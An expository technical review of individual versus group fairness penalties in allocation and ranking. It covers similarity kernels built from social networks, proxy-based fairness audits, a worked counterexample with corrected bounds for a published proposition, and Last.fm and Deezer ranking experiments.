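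When the matrix K is symmetric and its rows add up to one, every allocation is the mean plus a sum of such patterns, and at α = 2 each penalty is a weighted sum of the patterns' squared sizes. The individual-level penalty gives every pattern a weight of 1. The kernel penalty squares what is left of the pattern after averaging, so its weight is l². The residual penalty squares what averaging removes, so its weight is (1 − l)². The Laplacian penalty multiplies the pattern by what averaging removes, so its weight is 1 − l. These weights are derived from the definitions and are not a published result.

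| Eigenvalue l | Individual-level | Kernel | Laplacian | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a network with strong communities, a gap between two communities might have an eigenvalue of 0.9. The kernel penalty then gives that gap 81 times as much weight as the residual penalty does. For differences among close friends, the proportions are reversed.

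The middle row describes the blurred kernel from the previous section, with a similarity of 1 within ethnic groups and 1/3 across them. The gap between the groups has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the kernel and residual penalties give it the same weight. But Ana's advantage over Ben has an eigenvalue of 0, so the kernel penalty gives it no weight, and the residual penalty gives it four times the weight of the group gap.

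If the network is connected, every pattern of inequality has an eigenvalue below 1, so a strong enough Laplacian penalty would make everyone equal, but it would close the gap between communities last. In the smoothing method of Petersen and colleagues, with K as the similarity matrix, a penalty weight of 10 shrinks a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0 to an eleventh of its size, but shrinks one with an eigenvalue of 0.9 only to half.

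These weights are only a guide for real data, because few kernels are exactly symmetric after normalisation, and eigenvalues can be negative if people count for little in their own averages.

### Homophily helps one penalty and hinders the other

When a network has strong homophily, gaps between groups have eigenvalues near 1. This makes the network useful for the kernel penalty but a poor basis for closing those gaps by treating similar people alike.

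The Lipschitz condition has the same limitation. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues show that it guarantees statistical parity, meaning equal average outcomes, between two groups if and only if the "earthmover distance" between them is small. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the other. Suppose we can pair the members of two equally large groups so that partners are 0.1 apart on average. If L is 2, partners' outcomes differ by at most 0.2 on average, so the group averages also differ by at most 0.2. When the groups occupy different parts of a social network, we cannot find such close pairs, and the condition permits a large gap.

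A designer can reduce the gaps between groups by defining similarity differently, but this tends to require group labels. Zhao and Ng use labels to find the directions in which the groups' average features differ, then remove those directions before measuring similarity. Petersen and colleagues discuss a distance that gives little weight to sensitive attributes, and they liken knowing the right distance to knowing the protected attributes in group fairness. So a similar-treatment method that reduces group gaps can still depend on labels for its similarity matrix, even if its penalty doesn't use them. Zhao and Ng warn that a model can be very consistent locally and still produce systematic disparities between demographic groups.

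### Equality for everyone costs more than equality between groups

Giving everyone the same outcome gives every group the same average, including groups that nobody has recorded. This makes the individual-level penalty attractive to a designer who has no group labels. But it removes differences inside groups, which can make the ranking or allocation much less useful.

Suppose an hour of advice is now worth 4 points with Ana, 2 with Ben, 3 with Carl and 1 with Dina. If the adviser spends all twelve hours on Ana, the total is 48 points. If each ethnic group must get six hours, the adviser can give six to Ana and six to Carl, for 42 points, which is 6 below the maximum. If each person must get three hours, the total is 30 points, which is 18 below the maximum.

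The same holds when inequality is limited rather than eliminated. A limit on total inequality also limits inequality between groups, but not the other way round. A designer who limits only inequality between groups therefore has more allocations to choose from and can achieve at least as much utility. This also applies to the kernel penalty, by the decomposition of Liu, Usunier and colleagues.

A related bound for rankings first appeared in the 2024 abstract *Examining Distribution-based Amortized Fair Ranking*, and Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues proved it in *What's in a Query* (2025). They study amortised fairness, which requires attention to match relevance over a series of searches, because a single ranking usually can't achieve that. They measure individual unfairness by the largest mismatch for any one person, and group unfairness by the largest mismatch for any group after averaging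 attention and relevance over its members. They show that group unfairness cannot exceed individual unfairness.

In the simplest case, the mismatch is the difference between a person's expected attention and expected relevance. A group's mismatch is the average of its members' mismatches, in which overshoots and shortfalls cancel, so it cannot be larger than the largest mismatch among them. The theorem extends this to measures that compare whole distributions and meet certain conditions on adding and averaging. "Individual" here means that each person gets the attention their own relevance warrants, and the formula does not use similarity between people. *Equity of Attention* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, also presents group fairness as a special case of its individual measures.

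Improving individual fairness can harm group fairness, although Balagopalan and colleagues conclude from the theorem that it does not. If the job centre moves from 4, 0, 2, 2 to 3, 3, 1, 1, the individual-level index halves from 0.25 to 0.125, but the groups become less equal and the group index rises from zero to 0.125. The bound still holds, because the group index is no higher than the individual one.

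In their experiments, they reordered rankings to reduce the worst individual mismatch, then measured group unfairness. On data about doctors from RateMDs, individual unfairness fell by 70% and group unfairness by 62%. On one of two artificial datasets, individual unfairness fell by 62% but group unfairness rose by 36%. A version that compared whole distributions more than doubled group unfairness on that dataset, by the same measure. Group unfairness fell in most of the other tests, so reducing individual unfairness often helps groups in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

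### Pairs drawn from different groups

A designer who has group labels can compare similar people and still detect a gap between groups, by pairing each person only with similar people from other groups. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) does this for models that predict numbers or probabilities. It treats two people as similar if their actual outcomes are close, for example if both repaid a loan.

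The individual penalty squares the difference in prediction for each cross-group pair, weights similar pairs more heavily, and averages the results. The group penalty averages the weighted differences first and then squares the average, so an advantage for one group in some pairs can offset a disadvantage in others. A hybrid version for yes-or-no outcomes allows offsetting only among pairs with the same true outcome.

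Suppose the four clients have the same true result, so all pairs count equally. If their outcomes are 3, 3, 1 and 1, every cross-group difference is two, and the individual and group penalties both equal 4. If the outcomes are 4, 0, 2 and 2, Ana is two above Carl and Dina, and Ben is two below them. These differences cancel in the group penalty, which is zero, but the individual penalty is still 4. Unlike the Laplacian penalty with a block kernel, the individual penalty increases with inequality both between and within groups, but it needs group labels to identify the cross-group pairs.

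For any given model, the individual penalty is at least as large as the group penalty, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Berk and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by reducing each penalty on six datasets, on subjects such as income, crime rates and prison sentences. In most of them, reducing the individual penalty lost more accuracy throughout. In the datasets on reoffending in Florida and credit card defaults in Taiwan, however, removing small amounts of group unfairness could lose more. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Models with the group penalty were more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so they were trained with stronger safeguards, which can reduce accuracy. Reducing the individual penalty is therefore certain to lose at least as much accuracy in the exact optimisation problem, but only likely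 to do so in a model trained on a sample.

### Whether the two aims conflict in principle

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness only appear to conflict. On this view, the real disagreement is about why groups differ, and either side can use either kind of measure.

Binns's main example is college admissions. Suppose applicants from group A have lower SAT scores than applicants from group B. If the admissions panel believes the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores, or use a group measure such as equal calibration, which only requires predictions to be equally reliable for both groups. If it believes discrimination lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can require statistical parity, or it can keep the rule of treating similar people alike but count an applicant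 from group A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600.

Suppose the two groups' scores have the same spread but group A's are 100 points lower, and the Lipschitz condition lets admission chances differ by at most one percentage point for every 10 SAT points. The earthmover result then implies that the groups' average chances can differ by up to ten percentage points with raw scores. With adjusted scores, the groups' score distributions coincide, so their average chances must be equal. Binns is therefore right that similar treatment does not have to leave a group gap in place.

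This is little help to a designer who has no labels, because adjusting the scores requires knowing who belongs to group A. More fundamentally, similar people in Binns's example have an equal claim to a college place, whereas similar people in a network kernel probably belong to the same group. Their similarity depends on where they are in the network and has nothing to do with what they deserve, so two friends may need very different amounts of advice.

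Swapping the two kinds of similarity would produce strange results. A similar-treatment penalty based on friendship would push friends towards equal hours even if only one of them needed help. A kernel penalty based on test scores would push the average outcome of low scorers towards that of high scorers, removing the differences that the scores were supposed to justify. Binns shows that the principles are compatible when the designer can choose what similarity means, but for a fixed similarity matrix the two penalties still lead to different allocations.

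### What similar treatment misses

Even with a well-chosen distance, similar treatment may not be enough for fairness. Fleisher gives the example of a college that rejects everyone. It treats all similar applicants the same, yet those who could have succeeded have good reason to complain. Fleisher knows of no defence of the claim that similar treatment is sufficient, and concludes that it is at best necessary. The example is a weaker objection to using similar treatment as a penalty. Individual, group and kernel penalties would all be zero in this case, but the utility term, or a fixed budget that the system has to spend, rules out universal rejection.

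A more serious objection, from Fleisher, is that treating similar people alike depends on prior moral judgments. One university learns from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do better there because of racism on campus. Another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each can define a distance under which it treats similar people alike, so we can't use the rule to decide which university is fair. The moral judgment is made in choosing the distance. Defenders can reply that the distance is still a useful way to collect such judgments and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but points out that it gives up the claim that the rule defines fairness.

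Researchers have tried to learn the distance between people from panels of human judges. Averaging many judgments removes random errors, but Fleisher warns that it won't remove a bias most of the judges share, and recommends using group measures as a check. Without group labels, a kernel penalty could be a partial check, as long as its similarities come from a source other than the judges.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. If Claire retakes the SAT and scores 20 points higher, the committee still cannot choose between her and Bridget, although it clearly prefers the new Claire to the old one. No consistent distance can place Bridget almost no distance from both versions of Claire and also place the two versions as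 far apart as the committee's preference requires. Fleisher suggests that a partial ordering might replace the distance, though the constraints would be weaker. A network kernel largely avoids the difficulty because its entries estimate who belongs together and need not weigh one person's merits against another's.

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that someone can deliberately harm a group without breaking the Lipschitz condition. Suppose two applicants from one group score 0.5 and 0.7, and two from another score 0.3 and 0.9, so both groups average 0.6. We set every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and lower all higher scores by 0.1. No two scores have moved further apart, so if the old scores met the condition, the new ones do too. But the first group now averages 0.5 and the second 0.55, because both members of the first group lost 0.1 and only one member of the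 second did. Räz also constructs a version that reverses the order of people within the range, which produces a gap twice as large. Sorting scores into risk bands could have a similar effect even if nobody intends harm.

Räz also shows that the choice of distance can make the rule empty. If the data distinguish every individual and all distances are 1, any assignment of scores between 0 and 1 meets the condition with L equal to 1. The corresponding kernel is the identity matrix, which makes a similar-treatment penalty zero for every allocation. If everybody is equally similar, the similar-treatment penalty becomes the individual-level penalty. The kernel penalty has the reverse behavior: it becomes the individual-level penalty under the identity matrix and is zero for every allocation when everybody is equally similar.

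Defenders answer that choosing the distance is the point of the approach, because it makes a society's assumptions about fairness explicit, so people can debate and revise them. Räz sees merit in this but asks why those assumptions should have to take the form of a distance. The manipulations work only if the groups' scores have different distributions, they also hurt anyone else with scores in the same range, and a group measure could detect them.

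The defenders' best argument is that group penalties miss unfair treatment within a group. Dwork and colleagues objected that a college could vet its majority applicants carefully, pick minority applicants at random, and still admit equal proportions of both. The hardest-working minority applicants would then have no better chance than anyone else in their group. The kernel penalty has the same weakness, for example when the hours are 4, 0, 2, 2. A designer could address this by adding a Laplacian penalty, using the same matrix if similar people in it also have similar claims. With equal weights, the two penalties together give each pattern of inequality a weight of l² + 1 − l, which is always between 0.75 and 1. The combination is close to the individual-level penalty and would reduce utility by nearly as much. With a smaller weight on the Laplacian penalty, the designer could prioritize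 the gap between groups and still limit the gap between Ana and Ben.

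## What theory says when similarity reflects the wrong attribute

A network kernel can serve as a proxy for ethnicity only if ethnicity affects who knows whom. People also form links because they share a hobby, an office or a language, and the kernel doesn't distinguish these links from the others. Liu, Usunier and colleagues call such non-sensitive attributes confounding attributes. If cyclists befriend cyclists, the kernel penalty will increase with inequality between cyclists and everyone else, and the system may give up utility to reduce a gap that isn't a fairness concern. Confounding can also hide part of the gap between ethnic groups.

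### Several attributes in one network

*The hidden architecture of connections* (2024) notes that much research on social ties looks at one attribute at a time, even though attributes such as race and socioeconomic status can be correlated. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) models two attributes together. In its model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the product of one term for each attribute, and either attribute may have no effect.

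An attribute can seem to influence who links to whom even when it plays no role. Suppose colleagues form links only within their own office and ignore ethnicity. Two ethnic groups are equally large, with 80% of one in the north office and 80% of the other in the south office. About 68% of links then join people of the same ethnicity, compared with 50% by chance. A kernel built from this network groups people by office. If everyone in the first group gets one hour of advice more than everyone in the second, the office averages differ by only 0.6 hours.

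A network alone is not enough to identify which attribute produced it. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) prove that the problem of recovering the groups behind a given network has no unique solution, because different processes with different groups can produce the same links. Their example is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions. Researchers often treat the factions as the correct way to divide the network. Under a standard statistical model, the most likely division separates leaders from followers, and the division into factions comes second. When the model adjusts for how many links each person has, the most likely division is closer to the factions. Pupils in a school friendship network can similarly be grouped by grade or by race, so a designer who hopes to capture race may get a kernel that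 mostly reflects grade.

### How far confounding can move the kernel penalty

The simplest distortion is a constant similarity between members of different groups. In the shrinkage result mentioned earlier (Lemma 3 of Liu, Usunier and colleagues), two equal groups have similarity p within each group and q between them. The kernel penalty is then the true inequality multiplied by ((p − q)/(p + q))².

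Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other get a positive decision. The true inequality, measured by the squared coefficient of variation, is 0.16, twice the value of the index used earlier at α = 2. If similarity across groups is 80% of similarity within them, the neighbourhood averages are 52% and 48%, and the kernel penalty is only 0.002.

Lemma 3 describes pure shrinkage, but confounding attributes can also add inequality of their own. Proposition 2 is meant to limit both effects. It makes the following assumptions:

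- One sensitive attribute divides the population into two groups of equal size.
- Every outcome is 0 or 1, and exactly half the population gets a 1.
- The kernel is a sum of parts. One part gives similarity p to every pair in the same sensitive group and zero to every other pair. Each confounding attribute adds a part that is positive only for pairs who share a value of that attribute.
- Each confounding attribute divides the population into blocks of equal size and equal weight.
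- The confounding parts together have at most q/p times the total weight of the sensitive part.

If B is the true inequality between the sensitive groups, the proposition states that the kernel penalty lies between

(p/(p + q))² × B and B + (q/(p + q))² × (1 − B)

Here q measures the total weight of the confounding attributes, whereas in Lemma 3 it measures similarity across groups. This is why the stated minimum is above zero when p = q, while Lemma 3 gives exactly zero.

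The minimum comes from spreading the confounding weight evenly, so that everyone is slightly similar to everyone else. This adds q/2 to every pair, and Lemma 3 then gives the factor (p/(p + q))². The maximum comes from a confounding attribute that puts everyone with a positive decision in one block and everyone else in the other.

For a true inequality of 0.16, the stated range of the penalty is 0.04 to 0.37 when p = q. When p = 3q, so that the sensitive attribute has three times the weight of the confounding ones, the range narrows to between 0.09 and about 0.21. Even if the two groups do equally well, the penalty can be as high as 0.25 when p = q, so a designer who sees a penalty of 0.2 cannot conclude that the groups are unequal.

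### A counterexample with 40 people

The stated minimum is wrong. The following counterexample is a new calculation, not a published correction. A firm has 40 employees, 20 from each of two ethnic groups, and 20 places on a training course. The confounding attribute is the office where each employee works.

| | North office | South office | Both offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4 people, 4 places | 16 people, 8 places | 20 people, 12 places |
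| Second group | 16 people, 7 places | 4 people, 1 place | 20 people, 8 places |
| Both groups | 20 people, 11 places | 20 people, 9 places | 40 people, 20 places |

The example meets every assumption of Proposition 2. The groups' success rates are 60% and 40%, so the true inequality is 0.04. With p = q, the stated minimum is 0.01.

When p = q, each person's neighbourhood average is halfway between the rate for their ethnic group and the rate for their office. The offices' rates are 55% and 45%. The neighbourhood averages are therefore 0.575 for the 4 members of the first group in the north office and 0.525 for the 16 in the south. For the second group, they are 0.475 for the 16 in the north and 0.425 for the 4 in the south. The overall mean is 0.5, and the variance is

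(8 × 0.075² + 32 × 0.025²)/40 = 0.001625

Dividing by 0.5² gives a kernel penalty of 0.0065, about a third below the stated minimum.

The penalty is so low because averaging over offices cancels part of the ethnic gap. The second group does worse overall, but most of its members work in the office that does better.

The error is in the proof of Lemma 4, on which Proposition 2 depends. The lemma claims that the penalty is lowest when every confounding block has the same average outcome. To prove this, Liu, Usunier and colleagues take any other arrangement, swap one person in a high-average block for one person in a low-average block, and conclude from the transfer principle that inequality must fall. The transfer principle applies when some of the good moves from one person to another and nobody else is affected, but a swap between blocks changes the average for everyone in both blocks.

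In the example, we can swap a successful member of the second group in the north office with an unsuccessful member of the same group in the south. Both offices then have a success rate of 50%. This brings the 8 most extreme neighbourhood averages closer to the middle, as the swap is meant to do in the proof, but it moves the other 32 further from it. The penalty rises from 0.0065 to 0.01.

The stated minimum holds if every confounding block contains equal numbers from the two sensitive groups. The gap between blocks is then uncorrelated with the gap between groups, so it can increase the penalty but not reduce it. In practice, offices, neighbourhoods and languages are rarely so evenly mixed.

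The kernel penalty can also exceed the stated maximum. Suppose two groups of 20 have 14 and 6 positive outcomes, so the true inequality is again 0.16, and p = 3q. The confounding attribute pairs each of the 6 unsuccessful members of the first group with a successful member of the second, and pairs everyone else with someone from their own group who has the same outcome. The kernel penalty is then 0.239, above the stated maximum of 0.2125. The pairing moves the exceptions in each group towards the middle, which makes them look more like the rest of their group.

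### Wider bounds that hold

Correct bounds follow from a property of block averages. Let z be the list of everyone's deviations from the overall mean. Let s be the same list with each deviation replaced by the average for that person's sensitive group, and let c be the list after averaging over the confounding blocks. With several confounding attributes, c is a weighted mean of their block averages. The sum of the squared entries of c is at most the sum of the products of corresponding entries of c and z, so c lies inside or on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to z.

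If a = q/(p + q), the kernel penalty is proportional to the squared length of (1 − a)s + ac. The nearest and farthest points that the sphere allows give the bounds

(√((1 − a)B + a²/4) − a/2)² and (√((1 − a)B + a²/4) + a/2)²

| True inequality | Confounding weight | Stated range | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | p = q | 0.040 to 0.370 | 0.016 to 0.394 |
| 0.16 | p = 3q | 0.090 to 0.213 | 0.059 to 0.243 |
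| 0.04 | p = q | 0.010 to 0.280 | 0.001 to 0.289 |

These bounds are also a new calculation. They use all the other assumptions of Proposition 2 and may be wider than necessary, because an actual set of blocks may not reach every point in the sphere.

The correction matters most to a designer who hopes a small penalty means the groups are nearly equal. Under the original proposition, a penalty of 0.01 with p = q would mean a true inequality of at most 0.04, as with success rates of 60% and 40%. The corrected bounds guarantee only that it is at most 0.12, which allows rates of about 67% and 33%.

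### What a penalty of zero guarantees

If the kernel is a sum of block kernels like those in Proposition 2, a penalty of exactly zero still guarantees that the sensitive groups have equal averages.

The proof starts from a penalty of zero, which means that everyone's neighbourhood average equals the overall mean, so the similarity-weighted sum of deviations around each person is zero. Multiplying each person's sum by that person's own deviation and adding the results over the whole population therefore also gives zero. Each block contributes a nonnegative amount to this total, equal to its similarity weight times the square of its members' total deviation. Since the total is zero, every square must be zero, including those for the sensitive groups, so each sensitive group's average equals the overall mean.

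The same argument applies to the confounding blocks, so cyclists, offices and language groups must also have equal averages. With many overlapping attributes, this comes close to requiring the same outcome for everyone, and can reduce utility nearly as much. A system with a moderate β will usually leave the penalty well above zero, so only the weaker bounds apply.

Kernels built from real networks are not exact sums of blocks. For any kernel, a penalty of zero guarantees equal group averages only if some weighted sum of the kernel's rows equals 1 for every member of the group and 0 for everyone else. A kernel built from Laplacian eigenmaps is unlikely to meet this requirement exactly. With 17 coordinates, the best setting in the Last.fm test, a penalty of zero imposes at most 18 independent conditions on the outcomes of 2,785 users. It nearly equalizes the group averages if the groups nearly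 match a combination of those coordinates, but can leave a large gap otherwise.

### A range instead of a number

All these bounds depend on p and q, which a designer without labels does not know. Auditors who lack labels have a similar problem when they estimate a gap between groups, though they usually have more information.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. Lenders approve 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the richer neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poorer one. Overall, 55% of group A and 45% of group B get a loan, a gap of 10 percentage points.

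An auditor who knows only where the applicants live might assign everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood, which gives an estimated gap of 46 points. A weighted estimate, which counts each applicant in the richer neighbourhood as 70% group A and 30% group B, gives 18 points. This is still too high, because it assumes that neighbours from different groups have the same chance of a loan, and here group B does better within each neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues prove that such differences between groups within a neighbourhood are the weighted estimate's only source of bias. Neighbourhood averages in a kernel have the same weakness, since they cannot separate people who belong to different groups but have the same place in the network.

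Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate every gap between groups that fits the data. Their auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, such as surname or address, and another with the same proxies and group labels. In the example, the richer neighbourhood has 73 loans and 70 members of group A. Between 43 and 70 of these loans must have gone to group A, because group B has only 30 members there. In the poorer neighbourhood, group A may have received anywhere from none to all of the 27 loans. Group A's overall approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. Because there are 100 loans in total, the gap could range from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 points in favour of group A.

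More applicants would not narrow this range. Kallus and colleagues prove that even unlimited data cannot determine the gap if, for some values of the proxies, both the group and the decision remain uncertain. The range shrinks to one number if the proxies always reveal either the group or the decision. For example, if lenders approved everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the gap would be exactly 40 points. An auditor can also get a single number by assuming that group and decision are unrelated among people with the same proxies, but that assumption rules out any unequal treatment of the groups within a neighbourhood.

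These problems have affected real audits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used surnames and addresses to estimate race in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. When Chen and colleagues tested proxies on about 17 million mortgage applications with known race, assigning people to groups by location exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimate understated them. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating the missing attribute and correcting predictions as if the estimate were true generally fails to achieve fairness.

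The width of the range depends on the proxies. On a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues used county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. They got narrower ranges for an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where the proxies were genetic variants related to both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was clearly less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear.

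A wide range can still settle a practical question. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated 25,000 audits with three yes-or-no variables. The range always contained the true gap, and its average width was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. In their test on census income data, every possible ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below that level as a possible sign of discrimination, so the auditor would not need to know the exact figure.

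A designer who has only a social network cannot calculate even such a range, because the network contains no information about how its communities relate to ethnicity or gender. A separate sample with both network positions and group labels would provide that information, as census data do for surnames and addresses.

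## Ranking experiments with the group labels held back

Liu, Usunier and colleagues tested a similarity kernel on real networks of users from two music services, Last.fm and Deezer. They gave the ranking system the users' friendships but hid their countries or genders, then used those labels to score the rankings. The kernel helped on Last.fm, where most friends live in the same country, but not on Deezer, where friendships are almost unrelated to gender.

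### Showing every item equally to every group

As in the earlier job advert example, the test measures fairness to the users who read the rankings. Each item should get the same average exposure in every group of users.

The system has a preference score ρᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each user i and item j. It produces a stochastic ranking for each user, which gives the probability of placing each item at each position. A user's utility is again the sum of score times exposure. Only the first 40 positions count, and position k has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + k), which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second, 0.29 for the tenth and 0.19 for the fortieth.

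Randomizing the ranking can also spread a burden that a fixed order would put on one or two people. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) gives an example with four men and four women, where each gender must fill about half of the top positions. In the best fixed ranking, one man drops two places below where his score would put him. With a lottery over four rankings that all obey the rule, each of the four men has an expected loss of three-quarters of a place.

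The system maximises what the paper numbers as objective (17):

average utility − β × average over items of F̃(A(K, eⱼ), K1)

Here eⱼ lists item j's exposure to each user, and A(K, eⱼ) turns that list into neighbourhood averages. F̃ measures their inequality, with the neighbourhoods weighted by K1. For a list y with mean ȳ and equal weights, it is

F̃(y) = √(η + Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The constant η, set to 0.1 in the experiments, keeps the slope finite at perfect equality. The block kernel gives the group penalty, and the identity matrix gives the individual penalty.

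Suppose the job centre's website shows two adverts, for a warehouse job and an office job, in positions with weights of 1 and 0.5. Ana and Carl score the warehouse job 0.9 and the office job 0.5, while Ben and Dina score them the other way round. If everyone sees their favourite first, each has a utility of 1.15. The warehouse advert has an average exposure of 0.75 in both ethnic groups, so the group penalty is already at its minimum. The individual-level penalty is still above its minimum, because the advert's exposure is 1 for Ana and Carl but 0.5 for Ben and Dina. Removing that difference lowers everyone's utility to 1.05. At its limit, the individual-level penalty gives all users the same exposure to every advert, so recommendations are no longer personalised.

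F̃ does not divide by the mean because, according to Liu, Usunier and colleagues, total exposure is constant. The total over all items is constant, but each item's own total can vary. An advert with an exposure of 0.4 among men and 0.2 among women therefore adds roughly ten times as much to the penalty as one with 0.04 and 0.02 (ignoring η), although men see both adverts twice as much as women do. The system can also lower the penalty by showing an unbalanced advert less to everybody, because an advert that nobody sees counts as balanced.

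### Where the two exposure aims come from

Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022) introduced balanced exposure to user groups in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*, taking the idea from audits of job advertising. Their version needs group labels and weights every group equally, whereas objective (17) with a block kernel weights groups by size. They tested it on 15,000 Last.fm users in three gender categories and achieved near-perfect balance with very little loss of utility.

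Work on fair exposure for individuals started from the other side of the ranking. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum apply the amortised fairness described earlier, which makes attention proportional to relevance over a series of rankings. They measure unfairness as

Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

where Aᵢ is individual i's accumulated attention and Rᵢ the accumulated relevance. For the two job candidates with relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.79, proportional attention would put the first on top in about 51% of searches. The method reorders each new ranking to reduce the accumulated mismatch, subject to a minimum quality for that ranking. Equal attention for everyone is the special case in which all relevance scores are equal. The authors suggest it where the scores may be biased in ways nobody can correct, or where there is no query to be relevant to, as in a list of election candidates.

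The individual-level baseline in the Last.fm and Deezer tests equalises each item's exposure across users, regardless of how much they like it, rather than giving items attention in proportion to their relevance. A large loss of ranking quality under this baseline would not show that attention in proportion to relevance causes a similar loss.

However, pursuing proportional attention can lower users' utility and also make items' exposure more unequal, compared with a method that gives priority to the worst-off users and items. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) construct cases where this happens in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*. In the limit, total utility is a sixth lower.

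### One step of the optimisation

A stochastic ranking of 7,842 artists for each of 2,785 users contains about 171 billion probabilities, one for each combination of user, artist and position. The users' rankings also depend on each other, because whether Ana sees too much of an advert depends on what Carl sees. Do and colleagues solve such problems with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to maximise a concave function, and the Last.fm and Deezer experiments use their version of it.

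At each step t, the algorithm gives every user-item pair an adjusted score, which is how much the objective would rise if the user saw slightly more of the item. It sorts each user's items by this score, then mixes the new rankings with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 2/(t + 2).

Differentiating objective (17) gives the adjusted score, which is the preference score minus a correction. The correction is proportional to the item's excess exposure in the neighbourhoods to which the user contributes. With true labels, this is the excess exposure in the user's own group, so an item that women see too little of moves up in women's rankings and down in men's.

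Suppose men score a job advert 0.8, women score it 0.6, and everyone scores a concert advert 0.7. The groups are equally large, and the positions again have weights of 1 and 0.5. For simplicity, the correction is always 0.6 times the excess, although in the real algorithm this factor changes with the penalty.

| Step | Weight of the new rankings | Job advert's exposure to men | Job advert's exposure to women |
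|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Initially, the job advert's exposure to men is 0.25 above the average of 0.75. Men's adjusted score for it drops to 0.65, and their adjusted score for the concert, which they see too little of, rises to 0.85. Women's adjusted scores are 0.75 for the job and 0.55 for the concert. The new rankings therefore put the concert first for men and the job first for women. Mixing in these rankings shifts exposure too far, and step 2 corrects this. Each user's adjusted scores for the two adverts are then equal, so no further change helps. The exposure gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.17, and average utility falls by less than 2%.

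Do and colleagues prove that a single sort per user solves each step exactly, and that the gap to the best possible value after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The method produces a weighted list of ordinary rankings, and the system can draw one of them at each visit.

A live service cannot recompute everyone's rankings each time someone logs in, so Usunier and colleagues adapted the algorithm to produce one ranking at a time. This requires storing each item's average exposure in each group. With a kernel, every user has their own neighbourhood, so storing the averages directly would mean keeping nearly 22 million of them for Last.fm. But if the kernel is built from 17 coordinates, the system can calculate all of an item's neighbourhood averages from 18 running totals. A live version with a kernel looks feasible, although nobody appears to have tested one.

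### Two music networks

| | Last.fm Asia | Deezer Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,785 | 1,090 |
| Items to rank | 7,842 | 31,241 |
| Links between users | 17,017 | 3,623 |
| Average links per user | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Held-back label | Country | Gender |
| Number of groups | 9 | 2 |
| Group sizes | 142 to 613 | 432 and 658 |
| Assortativity | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If users in every group have about the same number of links, an assortativity of 0.90 means that roughly 91% of links on Last.fm join people from the same country, compared with about 15% for random links. On Deezer, about 53% of links join people of the same gender, compared with 52% for random links.

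Besides removing poorly connected users, Liu, Usunier and colleagues kept only users with at least 50 artists in their listening data and dropped groups with fewer than 100 members. They write that they filtered the networks "to highlight the community structure", which favours a method that relies on communities. A designer without labels could not remove the small groups, and without them the test cannot show how the kernel treats a national minority of 50 people.

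Most users have heard only a small fraction of the items, so the researchers estimated the missing preference scores with matrix factorisation, which infers a user's tastes from patterns shared across many users. They then treated the estimates as true preferences. This keeps prediction errors from affecting the comparison between penalties, but it means that "utility" measures agreement with the model's estimates. If the model predicts tastes badly for users in some countries, the results will not show those users' losses.

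### What happened on Last.fm and Deezer

The experiment compared four versions of the objective, each at many values of β. The first used the true labels, the second used the kernel built from friendships, and the third used the individual-level penalty. The fourth replaced the labelled groups with clusters from Louvain, a community detection algorithm.

The score was the group penalty computed with the true labels. The first version optimises this score directly, so no other version could be expected to beat it, and its result is better seen as a ceiling. The question is how much of the gap between the individual-level penalty and that ceiling the kernel closes.

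On Last.fm, for a given level of equality between countries, the kernel penalty preserved more utility than the individual penalty but less than the group penalty, which uses the labels. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no figures for the gaps between them, so it is unclear what share of the benefit of using labels the kernel penalty recovers.

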